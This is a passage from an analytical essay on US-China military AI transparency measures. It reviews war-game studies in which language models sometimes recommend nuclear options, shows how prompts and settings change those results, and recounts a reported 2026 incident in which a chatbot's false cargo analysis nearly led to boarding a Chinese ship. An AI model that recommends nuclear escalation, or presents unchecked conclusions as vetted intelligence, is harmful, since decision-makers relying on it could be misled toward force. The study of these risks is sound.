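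This inconsistency complicates a claim in War on the Rocks that some models, including China's DeepSeek, are more inclined to recommend nuclear options. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear answers in the CSIS test, but 78% of those answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. ERNIE, another Chinese model, had the lowest rate of the eight, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how aggressive its answers are.

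### What a model's choices can show about governments

Small changes in the set-up can greatly alter these results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two changes in a war game: a prompt that made the model reflect on de-escalation, and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. The prompt also reduced nuclear actions to zero, from only about one action in 400. Jensen and colleagues report that another researcher, Touchent, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

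A pattern that depends on a line of instructions or the choice of language is poor evidence of what Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would do. Unlike a leader, a model has no family who could die in a nuclear war and no generals who might hide bad news from it. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to the same questions, so nobody can say whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be.

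The results are better evidence about software that staff officers might consult in a crisis. A program that recommends a nuclear threat the first time an officer asks might recommend a blockade the next time. Two militaries that use such tools could tell each other how often their software gives the same answer to a repeated question, without revealing targets or tactics.

Published declarations may also affect this software's answers. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers by hand, and a quarter of those with China as the deciding state mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. If American officers used such a model to predict Chinese behaviour, China's public pledge would influence the prediction whether or not China meant it.

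The same review found that the test left out some plausible answers. On arms control, the models normally had to choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "none of the above", models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached. The crisis questions also had no option to send the rival a private signal or ask for more information, so the test could not show whether a model would have done either first.

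### Experiments that change what a rival reveals

A few experiments come closer to testing the measures themselves, because they vary what people hear from or about the other side. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS list of measures, found that Americans were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Voters don't set test schedules, but the result suggests that openness about a weapons programme reduces the pressure to race only if what rivals learn is reassuring.

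Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with nuclear threats and varied how much control people had over the launch. According to Payne's summary, threats backed by automated systems can be more credible precisely because they reduce human control. A government that promises to keep humans in charge, as both governments did in Lima, therefore gives up something that might help it in a confrontation. That makes the promise a little more meaningful than one that gives up nothing, but it also gives a leader who is losing a crisis a reason to hint that the promise no longer holds.

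The best evidence that talking helps comes from laboratory games unrelated to war. Daniel Balliet (2010) combined the results of many studies of games in which each player does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates. Cooperation was about one standard deviation higher when players could communicate, which is a large effect by the standards of psychology. Face-to-face discussion had a stronger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46).

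That comparison favours regular meetings between officers over a text link, though in these games a text link was still much better than no communication. The results may not apply well to navies, because the players typically risked small sums, shared a culture and had no reason to think the other person was planning to attack them.

| Study | Who made the choices | What the researchers varied | Did they vary communication or disclosure? |
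|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | War-game players | Nothing between games | No |
| Lin-Greenberg, 2022 | Security professionals | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | No |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | 580 war-game players | Cyber weapons and vulnerabilities | No |
| Payne | Three language models | Scenario, deadline and opponent | No, players could always signal |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight language models | Country and wording | No |
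| Horowitz, 2016 | American public | Information about others' weapons | Yes, but the information did not come from the rival |
| Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025 | British politicians and public | Human or automated control behind a threat | Yes, for threats |
| Balliet, 2010 | Players in many laboratory games | Whether and how players could talk | Yes, but not between rival states |

### What a direct test would need

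None of these studies gave a military hotline, an incident notice or a rival's test results to some players but not others, so the evidence that such measures would reduce misperception about AI is indirect.

A direct test would have two teams play the American and Chinese commands after a software fault sends an American drone boat into a Chinese frigate. In half of the games, but not the others, the American team could send a notice like the one worked out earlier. After each move, the players on the Chinese team would write down how likely they think the collision was an accident, then decide what to do. Researchers would need to record both the estimates and the decisions, because a notice might change the players' beliefs without changing their orders.

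The design also needs games in which the American team rams the frigate on purpose and can lie about it. If the Chinese players believed false notices as readily as true ones, the channel would be making them more trusting but no better at judging whether a collision was deliberate.

Such a study would be large. Suppose a channel cut the share of accidents that lead to shooting from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 90 games with the channel and 90 without. With two teams of four in every game, that comes to 1,440 players, about two and a half times as many as in Schneider's study. The games with deliberate ramming would require even more players.

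Researchers could run a cheap pilot with language models. Payne has published the code for his simulation, which already contains accidents that only one side knows about. Researchers could let that side send a notice, true or false, and see whether the opponent treated it as true. This would help them find a badly designed form before they paid for experts. But no simulation can show whether a real Chinese duty officer would be allowed to pass the notice on.

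### What each side believes about the other

Exchanging information can correct false beliefs only if some exist, so it would help to know what officers in each country think of the other's AI. The evidence is mostly published articles and remarks by individuals.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the Chinese defence experts who wrote them doubted that the People's Liberation Army had the data, sensors and networks to use AI well, and worried that AI systems might be untrustworthy or cause escalation. In the United States, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in 2021 that China was on its way to winning the AI contest and that the United States had no real chance of catching up. American officials told CNN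 in 2026 that they saw AI partly as a way to avoid falling behind China, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

Specialists on both sides thus tend to describe their own country as the one in trouble. They may be sincere, but such warnings also support requests for funding, which is a reason not to take either side's warnings at face value.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. It estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly the same order of magnitude as the Pentagon's spending, which didn't fit the idea that China had already won. But the records are six years old and leave out secret projects, and spending doesn't show whether a system works.

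Arms-race pressure depends most on whether each side believes the other tests its systems properly, and purchasing records can't settle that question. The journal articles are more useful because they show Chinese specialists worrying in print about reliability. American officials could learn this much by having more of the articles translated, without any agreement from Beijing.

### The Chinese ship

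In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The public learned of it on 18 September from Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an exclusive story for CNN. Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, and Outlook India relay CNN's account of how the mistake happened:

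1. An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
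5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely and found the error.

The third step probably caused much of the problem. Officers trust a standard intelligence report because they assume an analyst has weighed the evidence, and they could not tell from the format that a chatbot had done it here.

According to Report, four sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said the false report "almost started a war", and War on the Rocks has since repeated those words without saying that they came from a single source. All the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command didn't respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial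 product.

An AI-assisted mistake probably brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. How close this came to war is a matter of opinion. For war to follow, the ship's crew would have had to resist or Beijing to respond with force, and Washington would then have had to escalate further. A quick apology and the ship's release might have ended the matter, though the apology after the 2001 collision took 11 days.

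A check by American staff prevented the boarding, and the measures the two governments have discussed would have added little before that point. A promise of human control would have made no difference, because people asked the question and sent the report, and armed people were about to carry out the order. The operation would have complied with all three versions of the Shenzhen understanding that Scott Bessent gave to reporters.

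A call to Beijing before the boarding might have helped, but American officers would have had good reasons not to make it. If the cargo had been real, a warning would have given the crew time to get rid of it, and Beijing would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. A request to inspect the ship in a neutral port would have been more informative, because an innocent government would be more likely to agree than a guilty one. But Beijing might well have refused on principle.

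An AI incident channel could easily miss a case like this too. The software did not escape human control or break into a network, and its false answer reached only Americans. A notification rule based on loss of control, at least as the American glossary defines that term, would not have applied. Washington would also have been reluctant to disclose an embarrassing mistake it had caught in time.

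If the boarding had gone ahead, a working line of communication would have been much more valuable. American commanders could have admitted the error within hours, released the ship and told other forces in the area to stand down. China could have verified the release and the stand-down itself, but it might still have doubted the explanation, because blaming a chatbot is also a convenient excuse for a search that found nothing.

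Chinese specialists interviewed after CNN's story drew lessons for both governments. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that the two countries could work to keep technical failures from becoming crises without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, emphasised the old intelligence practice of checking a claim against several sources.

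A transparency measure could combine the two ideas. Each military would label any intelligence report that AI had helped to write, require an analyst to check the original sources before anyone used force against the other country's ships or aircraft, and tell the other side that it had this rule. The rule would be most useful to the military that adopted it, and would work even if the other side didn't believe in it. But several American officials told CNN that the government has no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools produce, according to Outlook India, so the United States would first have to write the rule.
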